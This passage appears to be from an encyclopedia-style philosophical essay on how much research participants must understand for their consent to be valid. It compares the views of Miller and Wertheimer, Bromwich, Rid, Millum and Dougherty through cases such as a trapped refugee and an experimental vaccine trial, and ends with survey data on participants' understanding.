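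PRIM&R's tribute raises its own objection about the low-risk trials. It questions whether risk should decide how much it matters that people know they are in research. Research aims at general knowledge and follows a fixed protocol, and a person might reasonably care about being part of that even if it does her no harm. A defender can reply that the depression patients had every chance to find out that they were in research, but this reply is less convincing if the investigator knows they haven't.

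A different worry is that the depression trial might show only that the researchers may go ahead, not that the participants' consent is valid. *Fair Consent Transactions and Ethical Pluralism* suggests that ethical pluralism, on which several independent considerations bear on what is right, may explain the model's insight better. A pluralist could say that the consent is defective, but that the low risk and the participants' own wishes make it acceptable to enrol them. The difference would matter to a participant who later learned that chance had picked her drug. If her consent was valid, she can't complain that the researchers treated her without permission, but if other considerations merely outweighed a defect in it, she may have a complaint even though the researchers did the right thing.

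Miller and Wertheimer write that "autonomy is not the decisive consideration in the validity of consent". Someone could agree and still think valid consent requires participants to understand a lot. Taylor argues that ignorance and false beliefs don't make a decision less autonomous, but that they can undermine consent, which requires more knowledge than autonomy does. If he is right, rejecting autonomous authorization as the standard for valid consent doesn't reduce how much participants need to understand.

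Replying to a later article that Miller co-wrote, Beauchamp says that matching decisions to participants' values and protecting their welfare are arguably ways of protecting autonomy. The depression example relies on both considerations, so he could try to use it to support his own view.

### Checking understanding according to risk

Bromwich and Rid (2014), in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, defend autonomous authorization against two of Miller and Wertheimer's objections: that it can't take account of risk, and that it denies investigators fair notice of when consent is valid. They still require participants to understand the material facts for consent to be valid, whatever the risk. But how much an investigator must do before she can reasonably believe that a participant understands those facts depends on the risk.

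In a simple study with three blood draws, a researcher can explain the study clearly and then accept a competent volunteer's agreement without testing his understanding. Testing whether he understands what a blood draw is would be close to testing whether he is competent. If the study adds a lumbar puncture purely for research, she might ask him to explain why he is willing to take part. For a first trial of a new brain cancer treatment, a colleague with no stake in the study might test the volunteer's understanding with a set of validated questions.

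They propose the sliding scale because a person's willingness to take part is evidence about whether they understood the study. Rational people usually become less willing to do something as it gets more dangerous, especially if they get nothing out of it. So a person who readily agrees to a risky study is more likely to have misunderstood it than one who readily agrees to give blood. The same goes for studies with controversial aims, such as research on the genetics of alcoholism that could add to the stigma some groups already face.

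Participants have responsibilities too. A person who could understand a study but doesn't bother to gives what Bromwich and Rid call "lazy consent". If the investigator reasonably assumes that he has understood and he is then harmed, she may not be to blame.

This account deals well with the objections about investigators, because they know what they have to do, and in low-risk studies it isn't much. It deals less well with the depression patients. If the investigator hasn't discovered their mistake and had no reason to suspect it, she can enrol them on either account. Once she discovers it, Bromwich and Rid say that she must not accept consent from someone who is substantially ignorant of what they are authorizing. But they think a complicated detail matters only if the participant might have refused after understanding it, so she could still enrol a patient who wouldn't care about random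 assignment, but not one who would. Miller and Wertheimer seem willing to enrol both.

### When the misunderstanding is visible

Suppose a patient in the depression trial says, just before signing the consent form, that she is glad her doctor will be choosing her drug. Fairness requires the investigator to correct her. Even if the original explanation was good, the investigator now knows that she misunderstood it, and trying again takes a minute. Millum and Bromwich similarly argue that researchers who keep using consent procedures they know people can't follow, when better ones are available, risk controlling participants' decisions in a way that invalidates consent.

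It is harder to say what the investigator should do if the patient still doesn't understand after several attempts. Bromwich doubts that someone who knows a consent is substantially ignorant could believe that it has given her permission. But the depression patient knows that she is joining a study and will take one of two standard antidepressants, and the investigator can reasonably believe that she has agreed to that. Her remaining mistake is about who chooses the drug. If she has shown no sign that learning the truth would change her mind, the case for letting her join is fairly strong.

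If the patient in the placebo trial is just as persistent in expecting treatment, the investigator should not enrol her, knowing that she may get none. Enrolling her anyway would take advantage of her mistake, and the accuracy of the consent form would make little difference. Dougherty's principle about the trapped refugee supports the same conclusion, because the investigator would be appealing to a choice that she knows the patient was too poorly placed to make.

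Some people who don't understand a disclosure haven't tried to. Ellen, who signed for her knee surgery without reading the form, preferred not to know. Crisp, in *Waiver or Understanding?*, reports Sreenivasan's argument that if autonomy entitles people to waive disclosure, it can't also require them to understand what is disclosed. Other people don't show whether they have chosen not to know or have stopped paying attention.

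Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who has epilepsy that drugs don't control. He is consenting to an early trial in which surgeons will implant a stimulator in his brain. The form is complete and the doctor talks him through the procedures, but Billy stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks nothing. He does seem to know that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside.

They agree that it seems wrong to enrol Billy like this. If the doctor used jargon or the form was too complex for him, the disclosure was inadequate. If the disclosure was good, they think his consent may be valid, but that the doctor also has a duty to help him make a good decision, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. On the fair transaction model, that duty also affects whether his consent is valid, because it isn't fair to accept a signature for experimental brain surgery from someone who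 is visibly not listening. On both accounts, the doctor should stop and find out what Billy has understood. If she doesn't, and the implant injures him, the accounts differ on whether she failed to look after him properly or had surgeons operate on him without his valid consent.

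## The view that one need only understand what one is permitting

Millum and Bromwich can accept Billy's consent because they think disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Disclosure prevents a researcher from taking over part of the volunteer's decision by hiding a risk. Understanding matters because someone who doesn't know what they are agreeing to hasn't agreed to it. On this view, a researcher has to explain a great deal, but a volunteer can give valid consent after understanding rather little of it.

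### Disclosure as protection against control

A robber who threatens to stab someone controls the victim's decision to hand over a wallet. Bromwich and Millum argue that a researcher who hides a risk also controls a decision that isn't the researcher's to make, by determining which facts the volunteer gets to consider. They call this "fraudulent disclosure", although it doesn't require bad intent, as legal fraud normally does. The researchers in Brooklyn who passed off live cancer cells as a skin test wanted to avoid frightening their patients, but on this account they still controlled the patients' decisions.

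Millum and Bromwich turn this idea into a test. The consent-receiver must disclose a fact if and only if:

- she knows it;
- she has reason to think it is relevant to the consent-giver's decision;
- she judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him.

Millum and Bromwich's test for valid consent depends partly on what the person asking for consent knows, because nobody can steer a decision by withholding a fact they don't have. They use this to explain why a hidden risk invalidates consent but an undiscovered one does not.

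The relevance condition protects researchers from complaints they couldn't have foreseen. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, describe Miguel, who has stage IV lung cancer and agrees to an injection in an early trial of an experimental vaccine. In one version of the case, beards make him extremely anxious, and he would have refused if he had known the lead investigator had a bushy one. His oncologist, Dr. Llewellyn, knew about the beard but had no reason to think it mattered to Miguel. She gained no control over him by leaving it out, so his consent is valid.

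The last condition is there because silence misleads people only when they expect to hear something. So a clinician misleads patients by not mentioning lumbar-puncture headaches, but someone who borrows a friend's car for an hour needn't say what it's for. Expectations vary from place to place. Where people believe that sorcerers use blood, a researcher who takes blood samples may have to spell out what she will and won't do with the blood.

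Sometimes a volunteer wants information that he has no right to. The man who refuses to support adulterers' projects may ask the researcher about her marriage. Bromwich and Millum think she can keep the answer private but must tell him that she is withholding it, so that he can decide whether to enrol without it.

A researcher can also disclose every relevant fact and still control the decision, if she should know that the volunteer can't follow her explanation. Bromwich and Millum give the example of Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease and is very wary of making her symptoms worse. The investigator tells her that a drug is "well tolerated" in "healthies" but may block the transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart. She can't tell whether the study is safe for her. If she signed at that point, her consent would be invalid, because the investigator has good reason to believe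 she can't understand facts he knows are relevant to her. He owes her a fair opportunity to understand, so he must be willing and able to explain the study in terms she could follow, and he must let her know that he is willing.

### Problems with the control account

Suppose Dr. Llewellyn hides a risk from Miguel, but Miguel already knows about it from another source. His consent seems valid, which might suggest that his understanding is what matters. Millum and Bromwich reply that Dr. Llewellyn tried to control Miguel's decision and failed. The attempt was disrespectful, they say, but only successful control invalidates consent. This is a reasonable answer, though it means that consent can sometimes be valid even when the disclosure test is failed. Strictly, valid consent requires the absence of control, and disclosure is how researchers normally avoid exerting it.

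Dougherty thinks Bromwich and Millum overstate the importance of control. He imagines a researcher who doesn't bother to hand out information sheets because she believes that nobody reads them. She has failed in a duty, but she doesn't seem to be controlling anyone or committing fraud. He compares her to a professor who writes a sloppy course description. Students who chose the course because of it can complain that his negligence influenced their choice, but he wasn't controlling them.

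The researcher with the unread sheets fits Bromwich and Millum's definition, since she knows relevant facts and voluntarily withholds them. But the idea of "control" explains less here than it did in the case of the robber. Dougherty instead proposes that consent-receivers have a duty to help people choose well, and that consent is invalid when it results from a breach of that duty. The duty he describes covers facts that a researcher can reasonably be expected to know, so his account deals better than the control account with a researcher who fails to mention a well-known risk because she hasn't kept up with her field.

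### What the consent-giver must understand

If disclosure only has to make understanding possible, it might seem that the consent-giver need not understand anything. Millum and Bromwich reject this, because we couldn't then distinguish consenting from doing something else. They require the consent-giver to understand three things:

- that he is giving consent;
- how to give or refuse it;
- what he is consenting to.

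The patient who thought his physician was asking about traffic didn't know he was giving consent at all. If he had thought she was asking to bill his credit card, he would have known he was giving consent, but at most to the charge. Knowing how to give or refuse consent means knowing, for example, that signing on a particular line grants permission. Millum and Bromwich think nobody is competent to consent without this kind of knowledge.

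Knowing what one is consenting to is harder to define, because every act has countless true descriptions. A blood draw can be described as "doing something to your body", which is too vague to be useful, or as a steel cylinder moving north-north-east at three kilometres per hour, which is absurdly precise. Millum and Bromwich use the purpose of consent to find the right level of description. They reason that consent changes what one person may do to another, so the consent-giver has to understand that change.

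Suppose Shannon asks Yusef whether she may kiss him. Yusef has a right that nobody touch his body without permission. If he says yes, he waives that right only for Shannon and only for kissing, so she may not cut his hair and nobody else may kiss him. So he has to understand that Shannon will be permitted to press her lips against him. He also understands much that neither of them has said, such as that she may kiss him now but not tomorrow, and that she may not kiss him in some places.

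Millum and Bromwich imagine a doctor who asks a patient, "May I draw your blood?" The patient thinks she is an artist in her spare time and wants to sketch his bodily fluids. His yes doesn't permit her to put a needle into his vein and remove blood, because he is unaware that the procedure involves these acts, which would violate his rights without his permission. Context also limits what a patient permits. A nurse who removed two full pints and protested that the patient had agreed to a blood draw would be deliberately misconstruing what he said.

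### How much a shared word covers

Two people can use the same word and have different things in mind. Millum and Bromwich deal with this by drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. In their hardest case, Dr. Al-Bishi wants to take a muscle sample from Vincent's arm. The form describes the needle accurately and she offers to show him the equipment, but he doesn't take up the offer. He imagines the thin needle of a blood test, but she uses a gun needle, which is so wide that he would have refused if he had known.

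Vincent and Dr. Al-Bishi don't have to picture the same needle. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, he understands her even if he expects a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. Communication depends on which category each person takes the word to cover. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented to the gun needle, however much it surprised him. If he took it to mean only the blood-test kind, and Dr. Al-Bishi meant the gun needle, they failed to communicate and he didn't consent to either kind.

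This is neat in principle but hard to apply, because Vincent may never have asked himself which needles he was agreeing to, and there may be no fact about which category he had in mind.

### Why the risks are not on the list

Millum and Bromwich argue that a person can know what an act is without knowing its risks or its purpose. A volunteer in a tuberculosis trial can sensibly ask, "What are the risks of this injection?" only because he already knows what he is being offered. They add that people often give valid consent without knowing such facts. The volunteer can agree to take a new drug whose risks nobody knows, and a friend can lend her car without asking what it's for.

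The argument shows that someone can give consent without knowing the risks, but the tuberculosis trial doesn't settle whether that consent is valid. The volunteer doesn't know the risks because nobody does, and an honest researcher will have warned him that they are unknown. It doesn't follow that he could validly consent while unaware of a danger that the researcher knows about and has explained to him.

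### Walker and Wendler

The philosopher Tom Walker holds a similar view. As Dougherty reports it, Walker thinks a doctor need only ensure that her patient understands what she will do under the descriptions on which it would be wrong without specific consent. "Cutting into your knee" is such a description but "starting at nine o'clock" is not, so a patient who gets the time wrong can still consent to the operation. Walker also distinguishes the information people need to consent from the information they might want in order to choose well.

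In his 2014 talk *I wouldn't have consented if I'd known that could happen*, Walker questioned whether respect for autonomy gives doctors a reason to inform patients. Uninformed patients can often still choose whether to have a treatment. Walker argued that in such cases respect for autonomy gives no reason to inform them, and that on some accounts of autonomy it gives a reason not to. He therefore looked for other grounds for the duty to inform. His position goes further than that of Millum and Bromwich, who base disclosure on patients' right to make their own decisions.

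Bromwich and Millum cite a 2009 argument by the bioethicist David Wendler that researchers should tell participants about randomization, but that participants can validly consent without understanding it. On this view, the depression patients who thought their doctor was choosing their drug could still have given valid consent.

Wendler has also questioned whether researchers must always mention randomization. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of work on trials that test treatments under everyday conditions, quotes his reasoning that randomization "does not increase risk" when existing data don't favour either treatment. He concludes that protecting participants in these trials does not require disclosing it. His opponents answer that random assignment removes an important protection for patients, the physician's personal judgment.

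Wendler's conclusion about randomization fits Millum and Bromwich's view, but his reasons may be different. They say he appears to hold the interests account. If so, he can excuse ignorance of randomization, because it leaves the participant no worse off, but not ignorance of a serious side effect, whereas Millum and Bromwich can excuse both.

It isn't obvious that defenders of this view should excuse ignorance of randomization, though. Patients arguably have a claim to treatment based on their doctor's judgment about what is best for them, and they give that up when they join a randomized trial. If this claim is a right, a participant who doesn't know about the randomization hasn't understood which rights she is waiving.

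### Consenting to a surprise

Even the minimal requirement that people know what act they are permitting might be too demanding. Dougherty identifies two reasons for accepting it. One is that people give consent intentionally, and nobody can intentionally permit an act without being aware of doing so. The other is that something has to determine which acts a person's consent covers, and the obvious candidate is what the person giving it thinks it covers.

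Neither reason requires the consent-giver to predict correctly what will happen. In one of Dougherty's cases, a nurse tells a patient that a physician will pass a tube down his throat and take cells from his stomach. The patient is sure she is mistaken and that the tube will carry a camera, as it did last time, but he says he is happy to consent to either. He has validly consented to the removal of cells, even though he believes it won't happen, because he can conceive of it and has said it is all right.

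Dougherty then considers someone who asks Cameron for permission to do something to him unannounced, as a surprise. Cameron agrees, with almost no idea what the surprise will be. He seems to consent intentionally, and his consent seems to cover the surprise. If his consent is valid, people can validly consent to an act without knowing even its basic nature. A requirement to know the act's basic nature would be close to empty if Cameron could meet it just by knowing that the act is "a surprise".

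A better reply is that Cameron implicitly understands what sorts of thing a surprise might involve. If the surprise were a punch, he could reasonably complain that he hadn't agreed to that, even though it surprised him. The best explanation is that he agreed only to a range of acts he had in mind, however vaguely, and punches weren't among them.

Dougherty makes the case harder by supposing that the surprise is entirely new to Cameron. The other person gently strokes a tendon in his forearm, which makes his fingers contract involuntarily. Cameron didn't know this was possible, so he can't have had it in mind, but it is still tempting to say that he consented to it. A defender of the requirement could insist that he didn't, and reply that his wishes might make the act permissible without his consent, since he wanted a new experience and couldn't consent to this particular one. Normally, though,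 one has to ask before touching someone, even if they would like it, so the defender would have to make an exception for cases in which consent is impossible.

Dougherty is inclined to think the defence succeeds, but he finds the debate "delicately balanced" and endorses the requirement only tentatively.

Millum and Bromwich may be able to handle the tendon case more easily, because on their account what matters is which rights Cameron waives. They discuss Ezra, who has never had sex and agrees to have it with his partner, Daria. He doesn't know what it will feel like, but he knows how and where their bodies will touch, and Millum and Bromwich think this is enough. Cameron could similarly have understood that a surprise might involve a light touch on the arm, since only the effect of the touch was new. He might also have a right that nobody else make his fingers move, but if he doesn't, the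 tendon case is no harder for their account than Ezra's.

This reply allows very broad permissions, such as "harmless things you might do to me this afternoon". Some supporters of the view may not mind, since they want to play down the role of understanding. But what such a permission covers depends on which acts are harmless, and whether an act is harmless depends on its risks.

### When the missing fact is a grave risk

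Dr. Llewellyn tells Miguel about the risks of the experimental vaccine, goes through the important points with him and gives him time to ask questions. Miguel happily agrees to take part, although he is very unlikely to benefit. After the first injection, she asks whether he is worried about the risks. "Risks?" he says, and explains that he is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor.

On Millum and Bromwich's view, Miguel's consent is valid as long as he knew that he was letting her give him this injection. So consent can be valid even when the person has no idea of a grave risk. But Millum and Bromwich think the duty of care they invoke for Billy applies to Miguel too, and that it can require a researcher to test what someone has understood before enrolling him. They regard this duty as less strict than the duty not to act without his permission. They challenge medical ethicists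 to explain why valid consent should require more understanding in a hospital than anywhere else.

Suppose Shannon wants to kiss Yusef and clearly tells him that she has a dangerous infection, but he doesn't take it in and says yes. She realizes this and kisses him anyway. She has hidden nothing, and he knows that he is permitting a kiss, but it still seems wrong to say that he has agreed to be exposed to the infection. Shannon isn't his doctor, so the natural explanation is that she has an ordinary duty not to endanger him. He could have released her from that duty by knowingly accepting the danger, but his yes didn't do so, and the obvious reason is that he didn't know about the infection.

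If people have a right not to be endangered by others, separate from their right against unwanted touching, then Millum and Bromwich's reasoning makes the understanding requirement more demanding. They hold that the consent-giver must understand which rights he is waiving, and someone who doesn't know that an act is dangerous can't understand that he is waiving a right against danger. Walker's formula has the same implication, since "exposing you to a serious risk of death" describes something that would normally be wrong to do without specific consent.

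Millum and Bromwich could reply that trial volunteers validly accept risks that nobody has discovered, so valid consent can't require knowledge of the risks. But Miguel thinks he is taking no risk, while a volunteer who has understood that there may be unknown risks knows he is taking a chance.

Millum and Bromwich could also say that safety is like the colour of Freya's car, something Miguel assumed about the injection and not part of what he agreed to. But safety might equally be like the type of needle, since a patient who hears his own doctor propose an injection could well take her to mean a reasonably safe one. In that case the two have failed to communicate, as Vincent and Dr. Al-Bishi may have. Dr. Llewellyn can at least try again to make herself understood, but the medic in Dougherty's refugee case can't. The refugee knows what he is permitting and the medic hasn't chosen to hide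 anything, so Millum and Bromwich seem committed to accepting the refugee's thumbs-up as valid consent.

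## The view that one must also grasp the main risks and alternatives

Dougherty doesn't think the refugee's thumbs-up permits the medic to move him. He accepts that people must know roughly what act they are permitting, though only tentatively because of the surprise case. The refugee already knows this, so Dougherty adds two conditions. The consent must not result from the consent-receiver's failure to help the person decide, and the person must be in a good enough position to decide, whether or not anyone could have improved that position.

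### When the consent-receiver fails to help

The condition about helping starts from a case that Dougherty adapts from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it elsewhere. A pedestrian takes a shortcut across the site, and the waste injures him. He chose to go in, but his responsibility for the injury depends on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to limit the danger, and told people about it.

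Examining a pedestrian's mind cannot settle whether he can complain that officials let him walk into danger. One pedestrian might walk past a row of warning signs without looking at them, while another crosses a site that has no signs. They are equally unaware of the danger, but only the second can make that complaint.

Dougherty generalizes from the case to what he calls the Facilitative Duty Principle. If A has a duty to help B make a decision, and A's failure to do so explains B's choice, then A can't appeal to that choice to justify interfering with B's body, property or anything else under B's authority. For example, a surgeon can't justify an operation by appealing to the patient's signature if she got it by not mentioning a serious risk.

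The surgeon's failure to disclose has to explain the patient's choice. If the missing fact was irrelevant to his decision, he can still complain that she was negligent, because she took the risk that it would matter, but he can't complain that he consented because of her silence. The distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply, since a patient who has already had the operation may not know what he would have decided if she had told him.

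The duty extends only to what one can reasonably demand of the consent-receiver. The researcher who hid the danger of a radium enema in 2000 breached it, but the one who couldn't have known about the danger in 1900 did not. A researcher in 2000 who had somehow never learned that radium was dangerous would still breach the duty, because people can reasonably expect her to know. Dougherty also allows that the drawbacks of disclosure may limit the duty, such as the loss of someone's privacy or of time that a physician could spend on other patients.

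The steps a consent-receiver can reasonably be expected to take change as he learns more. In a low-risk psychology study, handing out a clear information sheet may be enough. If a participant says that she can't follow it, the researcher may have to go through it with her, even though he did nothing wrong by starting with the sheet.

The same principle covers failures that have little to do with information. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes people think less clearly and worry less about risks, and the patient agrees to an operation because of the drug. In another, an officer threatens an innocent protester with prison unless he joins a research study. The physician and the officer have each made it harder for the other person to choose well, so neither can rely on that person's choice.

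### When nobody has failed

The medic has done nothing of the kind. He has three options, and he can't explain most of what matters about them:

- He can pull the refugee out now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysing him.
- He can wait for engineers, who could free the refugee safely, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill him.
- He can prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot.

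His gestures convey only that he proposes to move the refugee. He has done everything he can to help the refugee decide, so the Facilitative Duty Principle gives no reason to reject the refugee's thumbs-up.

Consent can also fail in ways that the consent-receiver can't prevent. If a physician watches a patient sign a form while someone else holds a gun to the patient's head, the consent is invalid. Dougherty therefore adds the Absolute Position Principle. If the consent-receiver knows that someone made a choice because their position for making it wasn't favourable enough, the consent-receiver can't use that choice to justify interfering with them. The position is "absolute" because how favourable it must be doesn't depend on what the consent-receiver could have done to improve it.

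His argument for the principle begins with why people need consent. Everyone has rights that protect their body and property from others, but people also need to be able to relax that protection to have operations, play contact sports or lend their cars. Making consent too easy to give weakens the protection, while making it too hard deprives people of interactions they value. A good threshold balances protection against access to these interactions, and there is no reason to think the balance always depends on whether the other party did their best.

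An account based only on which rights the refugee waived has trouble explaining why he must know his alternatives. It can explain why he must know about the paralysis without appealing to his position, by saying that he has waived his right against being moved but not a separate right against being endangered. But suppose he knows about the paralysis and doesn't know that engineers are on their way. He gives a thumbs-up because he believes he must accept the risk or die under the rubble. He understands and accepts both the act and the danger, yet the medic still shouldn't treat his gesture as settling the matter. The Absolute Position Principle explains this, because someone who thinks he has no alternative is badly placed to choose.

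Not every choice requires knowledge of the alternatives. A shopkeeper can sell someone a kettle without mentioning that it is cheaper across the road. Dougherty can accept this, because he thinks that what counts as a sufficiently good position depends on the choice. He observes that getting a tattoo and riding a roller coaster require different degrees of sobriety. He can also answer Millum and Bromwich when they ask why consent should require more understanding in a hospital than elsewhere. The requirement depends on what is at stake, and many grave choices are made in hospitals.

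### What the medic may do instead

Without valid consent, the medic has to decide on other grounds. Dougherty compares him to someone in John Stuart Mill's example who sees a man about to step onto a bridge that will collapse under him. If there is no time to warn the man, it is permissible to hold him back without his consent because that is in his interests. The medic must do what is best for the refugee, just as he would if the refugee were unconscious. Doing nothing might kill the refugee, so it isn't automatically the respectful option.

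This can change what the medic ought to do. If the thumbs-up were valid consent, it would permit him to pull the refugee out immediately. But if he has to go by the refugee's interests, waiting looks better, since it offers a 90 percent chance of a safe rescue. Dougherty thinks that a person's interests plausibly include their preferences and values as well as their health. The answer might therefore be different if the refugee feared death far more than paralysis, but the medic has no way to find out whether he does.

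Dougherty says that a thumbs-down might count for more than a thumbs-up, since it may make moving the refugee harder to justify even though he knows no more than he did when his thumb was up. Dougherty compares this to the case of someone too drunk to consent to anti-nausea medication. If she asks for it, the staff may be permitted to give it to her for the sake of her welfare, but it doesn't follow that they may force it on her if she refuses. A person has to be drunker for her refusal to lose its moral effect than for her consent to lose it.

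The asymmetry fits Bromwich's point that refusal, unlike consent, leaves other people's duties in place. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum divide competence into two rights, a power to alter claims and a claim against paternalism. They are discussing who counts as competent, but the division suggests a similar explanation for the refugee. His ignorance could prevent him from using the power to permit a dangerous act, while he keeps his claim that others not overrule him for his own good.

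Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, a legal article on the confinement of people who lack mental capacity, goes further and holds that respecting a refusal requires "no capacity threshold at all". The drunk patient's case does not support a claim that strong, since on Dougherty's account her refusal would stop counting if she were drunk enough. Even a refusal that counts may not be decisive. If the refugee waved away a medic who had come to free him safely, his gesture would be a reason to hesitate, but perhaps not a sufficient reason to leave him there.

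### Facts to disclose and facts to understand

One principle determines which facts the consent-receiver must disclose for the consent to be valid, and the other determines which facts the consent-giver must understand. Dougherty argues that the two sets of facts overlap but that neither contains the other.

The refugee needs to understand the risk of paralysis, but the medic can't have a duty to tell him about it, because telling him is impossible. So a person must understand some facts that the other party has no duty to disclose.

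Conversely, a researcher can have a duty to disclose a fact that isn't essential to a volunteer's decision, such as exactly what a drug's minor side effects are. Because the fact would help him decide, she has some reason to disclose it, and if nothing counts against disclosing it, she has a duty to do so. But he may understand enough to decide without it, in which case his consent can be valid even if he fails to take it in.

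| Fact | Can a failure to disclose it invalidate consent? | Must the consent-giver understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| A major risk that a surgeon can explain | Yes | Yes |
| The risk of paralysis that the medic can't convey | No | Yes |
| The exact nature of minor side effects | Yes, if it would have affected the decision | No |
| A donation that a candidate for office must make public | No | No |

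Whether valid consent requires disclosing a fact can depend on the person. Researchers should usually disclose who is funding a study for the sake of openness, although the sponsor's name has no bearing on most volunteers' decisions. But a volunteer who wants no connection with tobacco companies needs to know if one is funding the study, and Dougherty finds it plausible that concealing this would invalidate her consent. He leaves open whether the researcher should judge relevance from her point of view or a typical volunteer's.

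### Whether the requirement varies

If what counts as a good enough position to decide depends on the choice, consent to treatment and consent to research might require different amounts of understanding. Jansen, who discussed Ellen's knee surgery, argues that care and research need separate models of consent. There is a good reason to treat them differently. A surgeon is supposed to recommend an operation because it is likely to help the patient, so a patient who trusts the surgeon without following the details usually has that protection. A volunteer who trusts a researcher in the same way may not have it, because the study's purpose is to produce knowledge and some of its procedures don't benefit the volunteer.

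The difference also matters when explanation fails. In an emergency, a doctor can sometimes justify treatment by the patient's interests, as the medic does. A researcher who wants a spinal fluid sample purely for data can't, because taking it isn't in the volunteer's interests.

Still, whether a procedure counts as care or research is only a rough guide to how much someone needs to understand. Giving one tube of blood to a study is research and optional spine surgery is care, but the surgery calls for more thought. An account based on what the person stands to lose and whose benefit the procedure serves would handle both cases better than one based only on the setting.

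Bromwich and Rid also adapt consent to risk, but they hold the standard of material understanding fixed and vary how hard an investigator must work to confirm that a volunteer has met it. They reject the simpler proposal of telling volunteers less in low-risk studies. Although a reasonable person cares less about small risks, some volunteers care a great deal about them and could lose the chance to act on them. So the investigator should still disclose small risks, even if she needn't test whether volunteers understood them.

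Critics might say that this creates two grades of consent, a flimsy one for blood draws and a robust one for brain surgery. Bromwich and Rid reply that investigators have the same underlying duties in every study, and that these duties are simply harder to fulfil when the risks are high. A bank does something similar when it checks a customer's identity more carefully before a large withdrawal. The rule about whose money it is hasn't changed, only the cost of getting it wrong. (The bank's worry is mostly about cost, whereas theirs is also that misunderstanding is more likely in risky studies.)

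Bromwich and Rid's proposal would make dangerous studies slower to run, and they defend this even if it delays or prevents some valuable research. They point out that minimal-risk studies make up 40 to 50 percent of new protocols that go to ethical review, and that many of these would need only a clear explanation and an agreement. Sorting studies by risk is contentious, though, and they admit that some uncertainty would remain even if committees had good examples to follow.

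Differences in how carefully we check a person's condition can't fully explain why some decisions require more of the person than others. Suppose everyone knows exactly how drunk a customer is. He may be sober enough to consent to a roller coaster ride but too drunk to consent to a tattoo. No further test of his condition would explain the difference, so the requirement itself must be different. This example concerns capacity, but knowledge seems to work similarly, since a person choosing brain surgery needs to know about more dangers than a person giving blood. Bromwich and Rid can accommodate much of this, because there are more material facts about brain surgery. They still disagree with Dougherty about how many of those facts the person must grasp, since he requires only the central ones.

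### How good a position is good enough

The obvious objection to the Absolute Position Principle is that it depends mostly on what "sufficiently favourable" means. If the phrase just means "good enough for consent to be valid", the principle says only that consent is invalid when someone isn't in a position to give valid consent. The balance between protection and freedom gives the principle some content and suggests a higher threshold for choices that could do grave or permanent harm, but it doesn't specify where the threshold is.

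Dougherty suggests locating it by considering cases where communication is impossible and asking what the person would have to understand for their consent to be valid. If the refugee's risk of paralysis were one in a million, his thumbs-up would probably be enough. At 50 percent it would not be. At 2 percent the answer is unclear, and surgeons and patients would most like guidance on risks of that sort. The original case may also seem clearer than it should, because waiting for the engineers looks better than the option he accepted. Some of the reluctance to count his thumbs-up may come from thinking that the medic would be making a bad choice for him.

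Even an exact list of risks would leave open what it takes to understand them. Bair argues in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* that philosophers have asked what patients must understand, and how much, without settling what kind of concept understanding is. He objects to how institutions habitually treat it as a private mental state that information produces. Miguel, for example, might have been able to repeat every risk that Dr. Llewellyn mentioned while remaining certain that none of them could happen to him.

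Another problem is that Dougherty's principle applies only if the consent-receiver *knows* that the person is badly placed, but he leaves this out when he later summarizes the resulting condition. There he says roughly that someone validly consents only if they are in a good enough position to decide. Dr. Llewellyn learned only after Miguel's first injection that he thought the vaccine was safe. If her knowledge matters, the principle gives no reason to reject his consent to that injection, but she can't rely on his consent for the next one. If it doesn't matter, his consent was never valid, and she wronged him without being to blame.

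If valid consent requires understanding the main risks, including undiscovered ones, then the consent of the enema patient in 1900 would seem to be invalid, because he didn't understand the gravest risk he was taking. Consent to any trial with a serious undiscovered risk would seem to be invalid too. Millum and Bromwich use such trials to argue that valid consent doesn't require people to understand the risks.

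Keeping the word avoids that result, but it fits badly with Dougherty's view that a third party's threat can invalidate consent even when the consent-receiver is unaware of it. It would be odd if a hidden threat could invalidate consent but hidden ignorance of a grave danger never could. He would do better to say that being in a good enough position doesn't require knowing facts that nobody has discovered. The patient in 1900 knew what medicine could then tell him about the enema, whereas Miguel had missed dangers that his doctor had just described. This answers Millum and Bromwich, whose argument concerns only undiscovered risks. It also makes the threshold harder to state, because it now depends partly on what has been discovered.

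In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum criticize Dougherty's earlier argument that it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex, whatever the deception is about. They accept his conclusion but say his explanation conflates the disclosure and understanding requirements. This objection is weaker against his later account, which gives the requirements separate grounds. In *The Grounds of the Disclosure Requirement for Informed Consent* (2021), Dougherty praises their separate article *Informed Consent* (2021), which distinguishes the two.

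Wells applies the refugee example to a dispute about care homes. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that an adult who lacks the mental capacity to decide on their care arrangements may still validly consent to confinement by showing that they are content. Wells answers that goodwill and a smile can't replace understanding here, just as they couldn't between the medic and the refugee. He imagines a resident who loves the garden and the routine but doesn't know that the door is locked.

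The comparison is apt, but it supports the main-risks view less than it seems to. A resident who doesn't know that the door is locked doesn't know what she is supposedly permitting, so Millum and Bromwich would reject her consent too. Wells also relies on the resident's lack of capacity, whereas the refugee may be competent. To separate the views, we would need a case in which a competent person knows the door is locked but doesn't grasp some serious danger of living behind it.

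For the same reason, Dougherty holds that whether people who misunderstand a disclosure have consented depends on what they got wrong. A volunteer who can't name the study's sponsor has usually missed something she didn't need to know, but one who thinks an experimental drug carries no risk may not have consented to taking it.

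## How much people who give consent understand

Many volunteers underestimate the risks of a trial. In 2001 Steven Joffe and colleagues published a survey of 207 cancer patients who had recently joined trials at three affiliated Boston hospitals. Millum and Bromwich cite it as typical of the evidence. Twenty-nine percent of the patients wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. When asked whether the trial carried risks or discomforts beyond those of standard treatment, 64 percent said no or were unsure.

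Few of these patients seem to have been in a hurry. Almost half said the consent discussion lasted an hour or longer, the patients typically signed about six days later, and 90 percent were satisfied with the process.
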